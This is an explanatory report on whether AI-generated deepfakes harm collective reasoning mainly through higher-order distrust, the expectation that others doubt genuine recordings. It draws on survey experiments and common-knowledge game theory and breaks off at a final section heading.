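# Higher-order distrust as a harm of AI-generated content

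## What is higher-order distrust, and how does it differ from being fooled?

Higher-order distrust is the expectation that other people believe fakes or doubt genuine material, regardless of one's own beliefs. It has become a pressing subject because generative AI has made realistic images, voices and video cheap to produce. Most discussion of deepfakes, or lifelike fabrications, is about deception, in which someone sees an invented event and believes it happened. A growing part is about the opposite mistake, in which people stop believing real recordings. Higher-order distrust differs from both because a person can have it even if they correctly tell every real recording from every fake.

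### One recording, three ways to fail

Suppose a phone recording shows a town official taking an envelope of cash from a builder who wants a permit. The recording is genuine, and it reaches every resident within a day. The town can remove the official if enough people come to the next council meeting and demand it. Turning up with only a handful of others is risky, because the official will still decide who gets permits.

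The official's friends then circulate a fabricated clip in which the builder says that the cash repaid an old loan. Some residents believe the clip and conclude that nothing improper happened. This is direct deception, in which someone takes a fake for the truth.

Other residents never see the loan clip, but they know that cheap software can now put anyone's face and voice into any scene, so they don't believe the genuine recording. This is first-order distrust, in which someone personally doubts genuine material because it might be fake. Their caution may be sensible, given what they know, but it keeps them from forming a true belief about the official.

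Now suppose a resident recognises the office and the voice and correctly believes the recording is genuine. She expects her neighbours to dismiss it as AI or to believe the story about the loan. Her expectation that others will not be convinced is higher-order distrust. She pictures herself in a nearly empty hall with the official looking at her, so she stays at home. If most of the town reasons as she does, the official keeps the job even though almost everybody knows about the bribe.

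The philosopher Megan Hyska describes a closely related case in *Deepfakes, Public Announcements, and Political Mobilization* (2026), set in a town named Corruptionville. Its residents trust their mayor and distrust one another. One night the mayor steals public money from the town square. Every resident sees it through a window, and each believes that nobody else did. One of them, Betty, films the theft and plays the video at a town meeting. In the first version, nobody has heard of deepfakes. The residents already knew about the theft, but each now learns that all the others know too.

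In the second version, the mayor has been anonymously circulating deepfakes for some time. The residents have fallen for some of them, found out, and become wary. When Betty plays the same video, each resident recognises it as accurate because they saw the theft. But each also knows that the neighbours distrust Betty, trust the mayor and no longer take video at face value. Nobody has reason to think the video convinced anyone else, so after the meeting the residents still don't know that their neighbours also saw the theft.

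The windows in Hyska's story secure each resident's own knowledge, so the deepfakes can damage only what residents know about each other. In real towns, most people learn of a bribe from the recording itself, and whatever makes them fear that their neighbours doubt it also gives them some reason to doubt it themselves. The thought experiment establishes that higher-order distrust can do harm on its own, but how often it does so is an empirical question.

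### Beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief is a belief about the world, such as "the recording is genuine". A higher-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, or about what they think others believe, such as "my neighbours think it is fake" or "my neighbours think that I think it is fake". The term "higher-order" describes what a belief is about, not its quality. The resident who expects an empty hall may be right or wrong about her neighbours.

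In the limiting case, common knowledge, everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. If each student has heard this privately, the class has what philosophers call mutual knowledge, in which everyone knows but each may suppose that the others don't. When one student mentions the delay aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the students can now all plan on the delay together. In *Why is your head not exploding?* (2025), the psychologist Steven Pinker offered friendship as an everyday example to the Harvard Gazette. Two people are friends because each knows that the other knows they are friends, with no contract needed.

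The student's remark was a public signal, meaning information that everyone receives and can expect others to have received. A video that arrives separately on each phone may inform a whole town without being a public signal. On Hyska's account, video used to have a further advantage. Because people treated it as hard to fake, anyone who showed a video to a crowd could assume that the crowd believed it, even if the crowd disliked the person showing it. Without that assumption, a screening can still inform viewers, but they can no longer infer from it whether the other viewers believe the video.

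No one thinks through an endless series of "she knows that I know". Hyska grants this objection but expects the argument to survive if a few levels of such knowledge, or just confident belief, are enough. Game theorists have defined this weaker idea precisely.

### Two expectations that need separate evidence

The resident who stays at home may think that others believe fakes, such as the clip about the loan, or that others doubt what is true, such as the recording of the bribe. Either thought would keep her at home, so the two are easy to confuse, and a good deal of writing on misinformation does not distinguish them.

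The two beliefs are different and can conflict. If she thinks her neighbours believe any video they see, she should expect them to believe the genuine one too. If she thinks they dismiss everything as AI, she has little reason to worry about the loan clip. She can expect both only if she also assumes something else, for example that her neighbours believe whatever suits the official.

Harris (2024), in *Higher-order misinformation*, discusses the belief that other people believe fakes. Harris accepts, for the sake of argument, the critics' claim that false stories persuade far fewer people than the press suggests. Reports that exaggerate the number of believers would then mislead people about each other. Harris imagines a newspaper reporting that about 45% of Americans believe fraud distorted the 2020 presidential election, when many of those respondents only meant to show loyalty to their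 side. Supporters of the winning candidate read the figure and think worse of their opponents. Supporters of the losing candidate who had privately doubted the fraud story now have a reason to take it seriously, since the beliefs of people they trust are a kind of evidence. In this way, overestimating how many people believe a false story can lead more people to believe it. The argument is philosophical and covers misinformation in general, with deepfakes as one example. It gives no reason to think that people expect others to doubt genuine recordings.

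*Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* reports survey experiments that show the same gap for misinformation in general, with 6,273 American participants in all. The researchers measured what participants believed and what they thought other people believed. Participants tended to overestimate how many others believed false statements, but not how many believed true ones. This supports the idea that people exaggerate each other's credulity. It leaves open whether they also exaggerate each other's scepticism, because participants may have judged belief in true statements correctly or underestimated it.

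Researchers can measure people's expectation that others doubt the truth only by asking about it directly, for example by asking how many of their neighbours would dismiss a genuine recording as AI. Interviews offer a hint that some people have this worry. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, interviewed four social media viewers and two creators before designing a system for disclosing how creators used AI. Two of the viewers worried that suspicion of fabrication could weaken responses to real events. Two people are too few to show how common the worry is, but they were talking directly about AI-generated content.

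### What collective reasoning covers

Collective reasoning here means agreeing on facts, settling disputes by evidence, and acting together on what people know. A society can do fairly well at one of these and poorly at another.

In *Information Attacks on Democracies*, Farrell and Schneier (2018) argue that a democracy benefits when its citizens disagree about matters such as taxes, but that they need to agree, roughly, on how elections work, who won, who the political actors are and what they stand for. Some of this is knowledge about other people, and Farrell and Schneier worry about citizens who can no longer tell what other perspectives exist in their society or which voices are real. Their essay predates the current generation of AI tools.

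*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines how the International Criminal Court should respond when a party alleges that a digital exhibit is AI-made. A commander whose unlawful order is on video may claim that someone cloned the voice. The claim can be worth making even if no judge believes it, because prosecutors still have to answer it, which can delay the case and force them into an expensive dispute between experts. Dashti reasons from hypothetical scenarios, as the court has yet to rule on a deepfake objection.

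The Corruptionville and council meeting examples are about acting together. The residents agree on the facts but don't realise it, so their agreement doesn't help them.

### Three literatures and their vocabulary

The subject draws on three lines of work. Since Davison's *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), communication researchers have studied how people judge a message's effect on others and how they act on that judgment. Game theorists and philosophers have analysed common knowledge and its role in coordinating what people do, building on works such as David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) and a 1976 paper by Robert Aumann. Lawyers and political scientists, notably Chesney and Citron in *Deep Fakes* (2019), have studied how convincing fabrications affect trials, elections and public accountability.

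The three groups rarely use the same vocabulary, and some of their terms are easy to misread. Dashti calls the liar's dividend, the benefit someone gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake, a "second-order effect" of deepfakes, meaning a knock-on consequence rather than a belief about beliefs. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of public reactions to deepfakes in Sudan's conflict, uses "perceived deepfakes" in connection with the rejection of genuine material, which this report calls first-order distrust. The table matches the main expressions to the terms used here.

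| Expression | Who uses it | What it means | Term or relation here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic doubt | Dashti | An objection that a digital exhibit may be AI-generated or altered | A possible cause of first-order distrust; a route to the liar's dividend when the exhibit is genuine |
| Perceived deepfake | *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* | An alleged deepfake, which may be genuine | First-order distrust, when people reject genuine material |
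| Higher-order misinformation | Harris | Misinformation about how common or influential misinformation is | A possible cause of higher-order distrust |
| Common political knowledge | Farrell and Schneier | What people in a society broadly agree on | Weaker than common knowledge, since people can agree without knowing it |
| Third-person effect | Davison | The belief that a message affects others more than oneself, and the actions that follow | Third-person perception, for the belief alone |

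*When third-person perceptions motivate correction* distinguishes third-person perception from presumed influence for political misinformation in general. Third-person perception is the gap between how much a person thinks a message influences others and how much they think it influences them. Presumed influence is only the estimate for others. Someone who thinks that a fake would fool everybody, herself included, presumes a large influence but shows no gap. A study that measures the gap may therefore miss the presumed influence that keeps people away from a meeting.

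The liar's dividend, the benefit a liar gets from distrust, is also easy to misclassify because either kind of distrust can produce it. Chesney and Citron describe a public that doubts authentic video because it has learned about deepfakes, which is first-order distrust. The bribed official benefits just as much if residents believe the recording but expect each other not to.

### What "mainly" asks for

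To know whether AI-generated content harms collective reasoning mainly through higher-order distrust, we need evidence on how much harm comes from higher-order distrust, from first-order distrust, and from people being fooled by fakes. Higher-order distrust could be widespread and still do less damage than the other two. If few people fall for fakes, first-order distrust might still account for the rest of the harm.

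The philosopher Regina Rini, whom Hyska quotes, argued in 2020 that reflexive distrust of all recordings is a greater danger than belief in fakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar view from research on fake news that found small persuasive effects. It argues that if those findings hold, the harm is that voters "are licensed to disbelieve the genuine". The findings may not hold for today's AI-generated video, which the research, dating from 2017, did not test. Neither comparison includes higher-order distrust.

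Adding higher-order distrust to the account makes it harder to tell which harm caused an outcome. Suppose someone showed every resident what their neighbours really think of the bribe recording and changed nothing else. If the hall then fills, higher-order distrust was keeping it empty. If it stays empty because the neighbours do doubt the recording, the cause is first-order distrust, and the resident who stayed home had judged her town correctly. If it stays empty because they believe the story about the loan, the cause is direct deception. One cause can also produce another, as when a few loud doubters lead everyone else to think that doubt is widespread.

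The comparison also has to count only the higher-order distrust that AI-generated content adds. Davison described people who overestimate a message's effect on others back in 1983, so some of this distrust would exist without AI.

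## How much harm do fakes do by deceiving people or making them doubt the truth?

Most of what researchers know about direct deception and first-order distrust comes from survey experiments that show a fake to one group and something harmless to another, then compare what the groups believe. These experiments work well for measuring how one clip affects a viewer shortly after watching, but less well for measuring the effect of a fake that circulates for weeks during a campaign. The results also age quickly, because the tools for making fakes keep improving and several of the most informative experiments used clips that a careful viewer could recognize as fake.

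### Does a fake video deceive more people than a written lie?

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, compared deepfakes with other fakes in an experiment on 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. The researchers added an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, to some feeds as a deepfake video, a fake audio clip, a written story or a sketch by an impersonator. Other participants saw an ordinary attack advertisement or no addition. The video deceived 42% of its viewers, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video lowered opinions of Warren, but not significantly more than the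 audio, the text or the attack advertisement did.

Two-fifths is a large share of people to deceive with one item, but a written lie would have deceived about as many, so on these figures AI added almost nothing per viewer. AI may increase the number of fakes, since one person can now produce many clips cheaply, but the experiment did not measure that.

Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, had an undergraduate with no special training make the most convincing fakes he could of Irish politicians in invented scandals. They showed the fakes, mixed in with true stories, to 443 people living in Ireland and asked them after each item whether they remembered the event. According to *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, Hedrih's (2025) report for the news site PsyPost, 6% of those who read an invented event as plain text "remembered" it. The figure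 was 14% for audio or video deepfakes and 25% for a better-looking deepfake from a paid service.

The format mattered in Ireland, at least for memory. The effect on voting was less consistent. In some cases the fakes cut people's stated willingness to vote for the target by up to 20%, but fakes about Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, did not change it. Deepfakes did not consistently have a larger effect than text either. When the researchers asked participants at the end whether any of the stories were false, more than three-quarters picked out the fake.

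### Damage without belief

That last result sounds reassuring, since people who recognise a fake should be safe from it. Several experiments suggest otherwise.

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, measured separately whether viewers found a clip credible and whether they held a false belief after watching it. In spring 2023 they showed each of 802 Austrians one of four versions of a short interview with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In the original, she talks about the importance of Christianity in Europe. The other three versions had a caption claiming that she welcomes only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One of these used the original video, one added her voice from other interviews (a "cheapfake", or crude edit made without AI), and one was a deepfake in which she seems to state the preference herself. The table gives average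 answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Rating of her integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine interview | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine interview, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 4.01 | 3.54 |

Viewers found the deepfake the least credible of the four, but they believed its claim more strongly than viewers of the genuine interview did, and thought less of von der Leyen. The cheapfake raised belief in the claim at least as much as the deepfake, but its effect on her integrity rating was not statistically significant. All groups gave similar answers about three broader false statements, such as that most EU politicians oppose admitting Muslim refugees.

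Weikmann and colleagues think this may be because people can remember what they saw and heard but forget that they doubted it. The press had reported real discrimination against refugees of colour at EU borders, so some viewers may also have taken a clumsy fake for an exaggeration of something true. The finding on belief also rests on one question that closely resembled the clip's claim, and some participants may have repeated that claim instead of saying what they thought.

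*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, reports a longer study, whose design Petrova (2026) described in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In 2021 the team recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and surveyed them three times within a week. In the deepfake group, Americans saw a fake Nancy Pelosi, then a leading Democrat, sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol, and Dutch participants saw a fake Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, give an extremist speech against immigration. Viewers in both countries rated the fakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politician still fell, most of all among the politician's own supporters.

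The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. It did not spread to wider politics either, as Americans who saw the Pelosi clip did not view the riot more favorably. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the clips but did not repair the politicians' reputations. In another experiment, by contrast, 2,085 people saw fakes about an invented politician, and a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm, sometimes eliminating it. Viewers with no earlier opinion of a politician may return to neutral more easily, but neither experiment tested this.

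Other material can also influence people who find it less credible. In 2023, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues gave Americans a lesson on viruses, some with a synthetic face or voice (*Is Seeing Believing?*, 2026). The visible flaws made the lesson less credible, but viewers learned about as much from it. A University of Bristol study told viewers outright that a video was a deepfake. Even those who accepted the warning were still influenced by it, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement*.

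These findings make direct deception harder to define. If a viewer rejects the clip but still thinks worse of the politician because of it, the fake has misled her about that person. Counting only the people who believe the clip therefore understates the effect of fakes.

### How common are AI fakes, and can people spot them?

Scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found only limited systematic data on how common or severe they are.

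*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examines the work of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, from January 2025 to March 2026. Claims with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of its fact checks, up from 8% a year earlier. These figures don't measure the share of such claims in what people see, because fact-checkers pick claims that look false, popular or dangerous. Fact-checkers also can't always tell whether AI was involved. Of the 112 items in the study, Full Fact was certain of AI involvement in 33 and almost certain in another 13.

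Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues then judged that 46 of the 112 items had substantive potential for harm, in areas ranging from riots and vigilante violence to fraud, bad medical advice and distrust of the police. The other 66 had little or none. Some concerned trivial subjects, some were only slightly inaccurate, and in 24 cases too few people had believed the claim for it to matter. These are judgements about potential, so they can't show how much harm the 46 items caused.

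Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* describes an analysis of a Purdue University database, focusing particularly on the 2024 US presidential election. Most of the political deepfakes were not meant to mislead anyone. Some were absurd jokes, some promoted a cause, and many flattered a candidate. The number of political deepfakes is therefore a poor guide to how many people they deceive.

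Whether people can still tell what is synthetic depends heavily on what researchers show them. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, asked 785 people to judge whether posts came from a person or a machine. They scored the answers with a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of AI posts people call AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human posts they call AI. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A score of zero means people label human posts as AI just as often as AI posts, so they are guessing. The average score was 1.64, which Shen and colleagues call slightly better than guessing, but a viewer with that score and no bias toward either answer would be right about 79% of the time. Text without pictures was hardest to judge, at 0.87, or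 about 67% right. Social media posts that combined text and pictures were easiest, often because the picture did not match the words.

In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues at Utah Valley University (2026) showed 632 Americans a short video of a real or synthetic speaker arguing for or against an invented housing measure. The researchers didn't mention the possibility of a deepfake until afterwards, when they asked participants whether the speaker was real or synthetic. Of those who had watched a synthetic speaker, 16.4% recognised it, 58.7% thought it was real and the rest were unsure. Participants who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those who knew nothing about them.

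Across both kinds of video, 19.3% of participants answered "deepfake". Only 16.4% did so for the synthetic speakers, so the rate for the real ones must have been higher than 19.3%. People therefore called real speakers fake slightly more often than synthetic ones, which puts d′ at about zero or a little below. The students who made the clips used only publicly available tools.

Amacher and colleagues also concluded that the synthetic videos changed opinions as effectively as the real ones, but this finding is weaker than it sounds. They measured how far each person's answer moved in either direction, and had no comparison group that watched no video. Some of the movement may be the normal variation in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice. Also, a synthetic speaker who makes an ordinary argument about housing hasn't given anyone a false belief about housing. The experiment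 is strong evidence that people no longer notice a good fake, but it provides little evidence about how many falsehoods they would accept from one.

### Do people stop believing what is real?

Early evidence for first-order distrust came from an experiment published in 2020, with a representative sample of 2,005 people. Participants watched a BuzzFeed video in which the comedian Jordan Peele voices a synthetic Barack Obama and then reveals the trick, but some saw a version without the reveal. The researchers found no evidence that the shortened video misled people, but it left many unsure whether it was true, and that uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

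Two survey experiments published in 2022 tested the effects of warning people about deepfakes. Participants who read about deepfakes became no better at spotting manipulated political videos, so their sensitivity, in the terms above, did not rise. They did become more likely to call the videos they watched fake, including the real ones.

People also doubt real clips selectively. In a second task in 2020, Barari and colleagues asked their participants to sort eight news videos into real and fake. One real clip showed Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. Half of the Republicans judged it authentic, but only 20% of the Democrats did. More Republicans than Democrats also believed a real clip of Donald Trump urging caution about COVID-19 (81% against 58%). Party loyalty affected judgements of real videos more than judgements of deepfakes.

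It is hard to say how much of this doubt AI caused. Partisans dismissed embarrassing news long before deepfakes, and people told to look for fakes become suspicious of everything on the list. In Ireland, 33% of participants called a true story false, but the researchers had already raised that possibility. Shen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking people whether they believed a post as well as whether a machine had made it. The more people thought a machine had made a post, the less willing they were to believe or share it, which would count against a genuine post that looked synthetic.

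Only a few studies follow what people do once they become suspicious. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) followed readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two online quizzes. Half had to say which pictures in three pairs were AI-generated, and the other half had to say where news photographs were taken. Only 28% of answers on the AI quiz were correct, compared with 88% on the other, so readers who took the AI quiz learned how easily a picture could fool them.

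Readers who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers normally vary). Their trust in news fell by about 0.1 on a combined index. It fell for every outlet and platform in the survey, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. Readers in the comparison group rated their trust in the paper at about 2.9 out of 3, and the quiz lowered that by 0.02.

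The researchers could match the quiz to site activity for about 6,000 participants. Among those who had taken the AI quiz, daily visits rose by 2.5% over the next three days compared with the other group, mostly for politics and economics. The gain shrank over the following weeks. After five months, roughly 3% of subscribers who had taken the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with roughly 4% of the rest.

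Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers value a source less when its reports are more error-prone. AI adds the same amount of error, Δ, to every ordinary source. A trustworthy outlet can filter some of it out, so its error grows by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Trust in the outlet falls because it is less reliable than before. But the alternatives have worsened more, so if the outlet is good enough, more people want it.

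The experiment covers a favourable case, because about 94% of the participants already subscribed to a serious newspaper and could turn to it when they became uneasy. People who get their news from short videos may have no comparable source. The effect on attitudes may also be brief or depend on timing, because a survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no detectable effect on worry or trust. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a fall in trust as a fall in knowledge. Readers who trust every source slightly less and spend more time with the best one may end up better informed. The researchers did not test whether this happened, or whether readers began to reject true reports.

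### How a small average can hide large harm

Most of these effects are modest. On a seven-point scale, the von der Leyen deepfake moved opinions by about half a point, and the damage to Pelosi and Buma had mostly faded within a week. Fakes can still do harm, because a few people can bear a heavy loss even when the average effect per viewer is tiny.

If a scam that used a cloned voice to ask for money reached 100,000 people and 100 of them lost £5,000 each, the average loss would be £5. An experiment with 800 participants would include fewer than one victim on average, so it would probably find no effect, which would be accurate for the typical person.

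If a fake persuades one voter in a hundred to switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two moves by two percentage points, enough to decide a close race. An experiment with 400 people in each of two groups would usually have to find a difference of about seven points in a candidate's support for the result to be statistically significant. Experiments of that size can rule out one clip causing a landslide, but not one clip changing who wins a close race.

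Averages across clips also hide large differences. In the 2020 sorting task, 89% of participants spotted a deepfake in which Trump resigns before the election, but only 21% spotted a more plausible one in which Hillary Clinton makes a dull point about her opponent's tax plan. An American and Dutch experiment with 1,187 participants found that a plausible deepfake of a politician was more credible than an implausible one, but the implausible one did more damage to the politician's standing.

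The harm also depends on when a fake appears and whom it targets. In January 2024 about 20,000 New Hampshire residents received a call in which a fake Joe Biden encouraged them to skip the state's primary. Anyone who believed it and stayed at home lost their vote, and a later correction could not restore it. A sexually explicit fake harms one identifiable person, whether or not viewers think the images are real. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians' Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports that these fakes do political harm as well.

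Not all of this counts as harm to collective reasoning. A pensioner who loses savings to a cloned voice is seriously harmed by direct deception, but the town can still argue sensibly about its council. The fake call in New Hampshire is different because it interfered with a collective decision, and so is a false story about a crime that brings a crowd on to the streets. A fair comparison between deception and distrust must leave out much of what makes deepfakes frightening but include the rare cases that matter politically.

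### When doubt is the right response

First-order distrust of a genuine clip can be reasonable, because the viewer doesn't know that the clip is genuine. Whether it is reasonable depends on how common fakes of that kind are and how well she can spot them.

Suppose that one in five clips of a certain type is fake. A viewer notices something wrong in 80% of the fakes and wrongly suspects 10% of the real clips. She watches a clip and notices nothing wrong. Out of 100 clips of this type, she would notice nothing wrong in 72 of the 80 real ones and 4 of the 20 fakes, so the chance that this clip is real is 72 out of 76, or about 95%.

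If the fakes improve until she can't spot any, as the Utah results suggest may already be happening with talking heads, the absence of visible flaws is no longer evidence that a clip is real. The chance that it is real drops to 80%, the share of real clips she started with. She should become less confident, and a campaign to restore her old confidence would make her judgement worse. But a genuine recording of a bribe now persuades her less than it used to, and AI caused that loss without leading her into any error of reasoning. She can recover some of it by checking who published the clip and whether anyone else saw the event, much as the German readers went back to a newspaper they knew.

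The same arithmetic shows when doubt goes too far. When one clip in five is fake and she can't tell which, she is wrong 20% of the time if she believes everything and 80% of the time if she believes nothing. The blanket suspicion that the 2022 warnings encouraged leads to fewer errors than blanket trust only where most clips are fake. Most of the Utah participants assumed that the speaker was real, which is a sensible habit where most videos of people talking are real. The habit failed in the experiment because two of the four videos were synthetic.

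No share of fakes can justify the partisan pattern in the 2020 sorting task. A Democrat who doubts the Obama clip and a Republican who accepts it are judging the same video, with the same number of deepfakes in circulation. At least one of them is letting Obama's party influence their estimate of how likely the video is to be fake.

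## Why does it matter what people think others believe?

Many choices turn out well only if other people choose the same way. Drivers keep to the right because oncoming drivers do, and a shopkeeper accepts banknotes because her suppliers will accept them too. People making these choices need accurate beliefs about each other as well as about the world, and a fake can distort someone's beliefs about other people even if it never fools her. Philosophers and game theorists worked out the logic of these choices decades ago. Their results show which beliefs the people in the town with the bribed official need before they can act, and how easily they can lose those beliefs.

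### Conventions, agreement and ceremonies

David Lewis wrote *Convention* (1969) partly to explain how a language can rest on agreement when people would already need a language to reach one. On his account, a convention requires no spoken agreement. It is a habit that people follow because they expect others to follow it, and that they would drop if others did. Lewis also required these expectations to be common knowledge. Without that, two drivers who both know the rule is to keep right can still collide on a narrow road. One has foreign number plates and thinks the other driver takes her for a visitor who will keep left. She expects him to move to his left to avoid her, so she moves to her left too. If he trusts her to know the rule and keeps right, they collide.

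*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defined common knowledge mathematically, in a way that avoids having to check an endless list of "she knows that he knows". People have common knowledge of a fact if it follows from a public event, which is an event that cannot happen without everyone knowing that it has happened. For example, a screening in the town square is a public event if everyone attends and can see the rest of the crowd.

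Aumann also proved that if two people start with the same view of how likely something is and then see different evidence, their updated estimates must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge. Suppose one resident thinks the bribe recording is 90% likely to be genuine and another thinks it is 30% likely. Each estimate is a clue to evidence that the other person lacks, so both should adjust until they agree. The second resident's estimate is a much less useful clue if the first suspects that the second has fallen for the fabricated loan clip. Higher-order distrust can therefore prolong a disagreement about facts as well as prevent people from acting on facts they agree about. However, the theorem assumes a shared starting point, which partisans often lack, so many disagreements would persist without any distrust.

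Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001) argues that ceremonies let each person in a crowd see that the others are watching too. Chwe also found, as Morris and Shin (2002) recount in *Social Value of Public Information*, that advertisers pay more per viewer when the audience is large, and that goods with a prominent social side are more likely to be advertised in these expensive slots. A buyer of such a good cares whether other people will buy it, and a popular broadcast lets her infer that they have seen the advertisement. Advertisers seem to be paying extra for viewers to know that others saw the advertisement, in addition to seeing it themselves, although they may have other reasons to pay more for a large audience.

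### The bribe example in numbers

Suppose a resident who joins the protest at the council meeting gains 1 point if at least half the town joins and loses 1 point otherwise. Staying home earns 0 points. Eighty percent of residents believe the recording is genuine, and only they would consider joining.

If a resident thinks there is a chance q that half the town will turn up, joining is worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

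which is positive only if q is above one half. She should join if she thinks the protest is more likely than not to reach that size. The table shows what happens under three sets of beliefs.

| What residents believe about each other | Turnout that a resident can expect | Can the protest succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| It is common knowledge that 80% accept the recording | 80% if people expect a protest, none if they don't | Yes |
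| Everyone thinks only 40% accept it | 40% at most | No |
| Everyone knows that 80% accept it but thinks others put the figure at 40% | None, since the others think a protest must fail | No |

In all three towns, 80% of residents accept the recording, so a survey of private beliefs would find no difference between them. In the second town, residents are wrong about what their neighbours think of the recording. In the third, they are right about that and wrong only about their neighbours' estimates of each other. If the council privately sent every household in the second town the true figure, without mentioning that the others had received it too, that town would become like the third, and the hall would still be empty.

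*Community by Design* (2025) makes the general point that a community's common beliefs can differ from the average belief of its members. If everyone changes their mind in private but has no public forum to say so, the old belief still determines what they expect of each other.

Everyone might stay home in the first case too. If nobody plans to go, a resident who goes alone loses a point, so nobody can do better by changing only her own choice. Game theorists call such a set of choices an equilibrium, and this one exists even in a town with perfect common knowledge. Common knowledge makes the protest possible, but people still need a reason to expect each other on the night, such as a fixed date and an organiser everyone has heard of. An empty hall is therefore weak evidence that higher-order distrust kept people away.

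The distrust also doesn't have to be universal for the protest to fail. The protest needs 50% of the town, and 80% accept the recording. It fails if more than 30% of the town, or three in eight of those who accept the recording, stay home because they think their neighbours are unconvinced. It would also fail if the same number stopped believing the recording themselves, so higher-order distrust does no more damage per person here than first-order distrust. If it does more harm overall, it must be more common or harder to correct. A resident can examine a recording again, but she can only guess at her neighbours' beliefs from what they say and do.

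The official can also make doubt a stronger deterrent by punishing people who join a failed protest. If he denies permits to everyone who attended, the loss might be 4 points instead of 1, and joining is worthwhile only if q is above 4/5. With a loss of L points the threshold is L/(1 + L), so the more he can punish people, the less doubt he has to spread to stop them from joining.

### Why private messages don't add up

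Residents might try to solve the problem by messaging each other. One forwards the recording, her friend replies that he believes it, she answers that she is glad to hear it, and so on. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that such an exchange can fail to solve the problem however long it continues. In his version, the players' computers confirm each e-mail automatically. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, retell the problem with two generals on opposite hills.

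The enemy camps in the valley between them, and only the first general learns whether it is prepared. If it is unprepared, he sends a messenger to the second general, and they send confirmations back and forth until a messenger gets lost. An attack succeeds only if the enemy is unprepared and both generals attack. Success is worth 1 to each, and a general who joins a failed attack suffers a loss. Morris and Shin suppose that the loss is very large, but a loss of 1, as in the bribe example, is enough. Suppose the enemy is prepared half the time and each messenger has a 1% chance of getting lost.

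1. The second general has received nothing. Either the enemy is prepared, so nobody sent a message, or the message got lost. The first explanation is about 99% likely, so he stays put.
2. The first general has sent a message and heard nothing back. Either his messenger got lost, with a chance of 1%, or the messenger arrived and the confirmation got lost, with a chance of 0.99%. It is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, that his own messenger got lost. In that case the second general stays put, so the first does too.
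3. The second general has received the message, confirmed it, and heard nothing more. By the same sum, it is 50.3% likely that his confirmation got lost. The first general would then stay put, so the second does too.

The same reasoning applies at every later step. After fifty successful messages, both generals know that the enemy is unprepared, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels, yet neither attacks.

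The generals' self-interest matters here. Morris and Shin's 1996 paper shows that two generals who follow orders can coordinate almost perfectly. The first attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second attacks whenever he has received at least one message. With these numbers, both attack 99% of the time when the enemy is unprepared. But the plan requires the first general to attack even when he has heard nothing back and thinks he will probably be alone. A loyal officer might do that, but a resident waiting for the official to decide on a permit has no orders to follow and more to lose.

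*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) applies this result to revolts in an age of personalised media. If everyone sees a different selection of posts, nobody receives a public signal of how discontented the country is, and people stay home however angry they are. The paper accepts that the same platforms make organising easier, and treats the net effect as an empirical question. Under this argument, a town that gets its news through separate feeds would have trouble acting together even if every clip were genuine, so the problem is harder to blame on AI-generated content.

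### Nearly common knowledge

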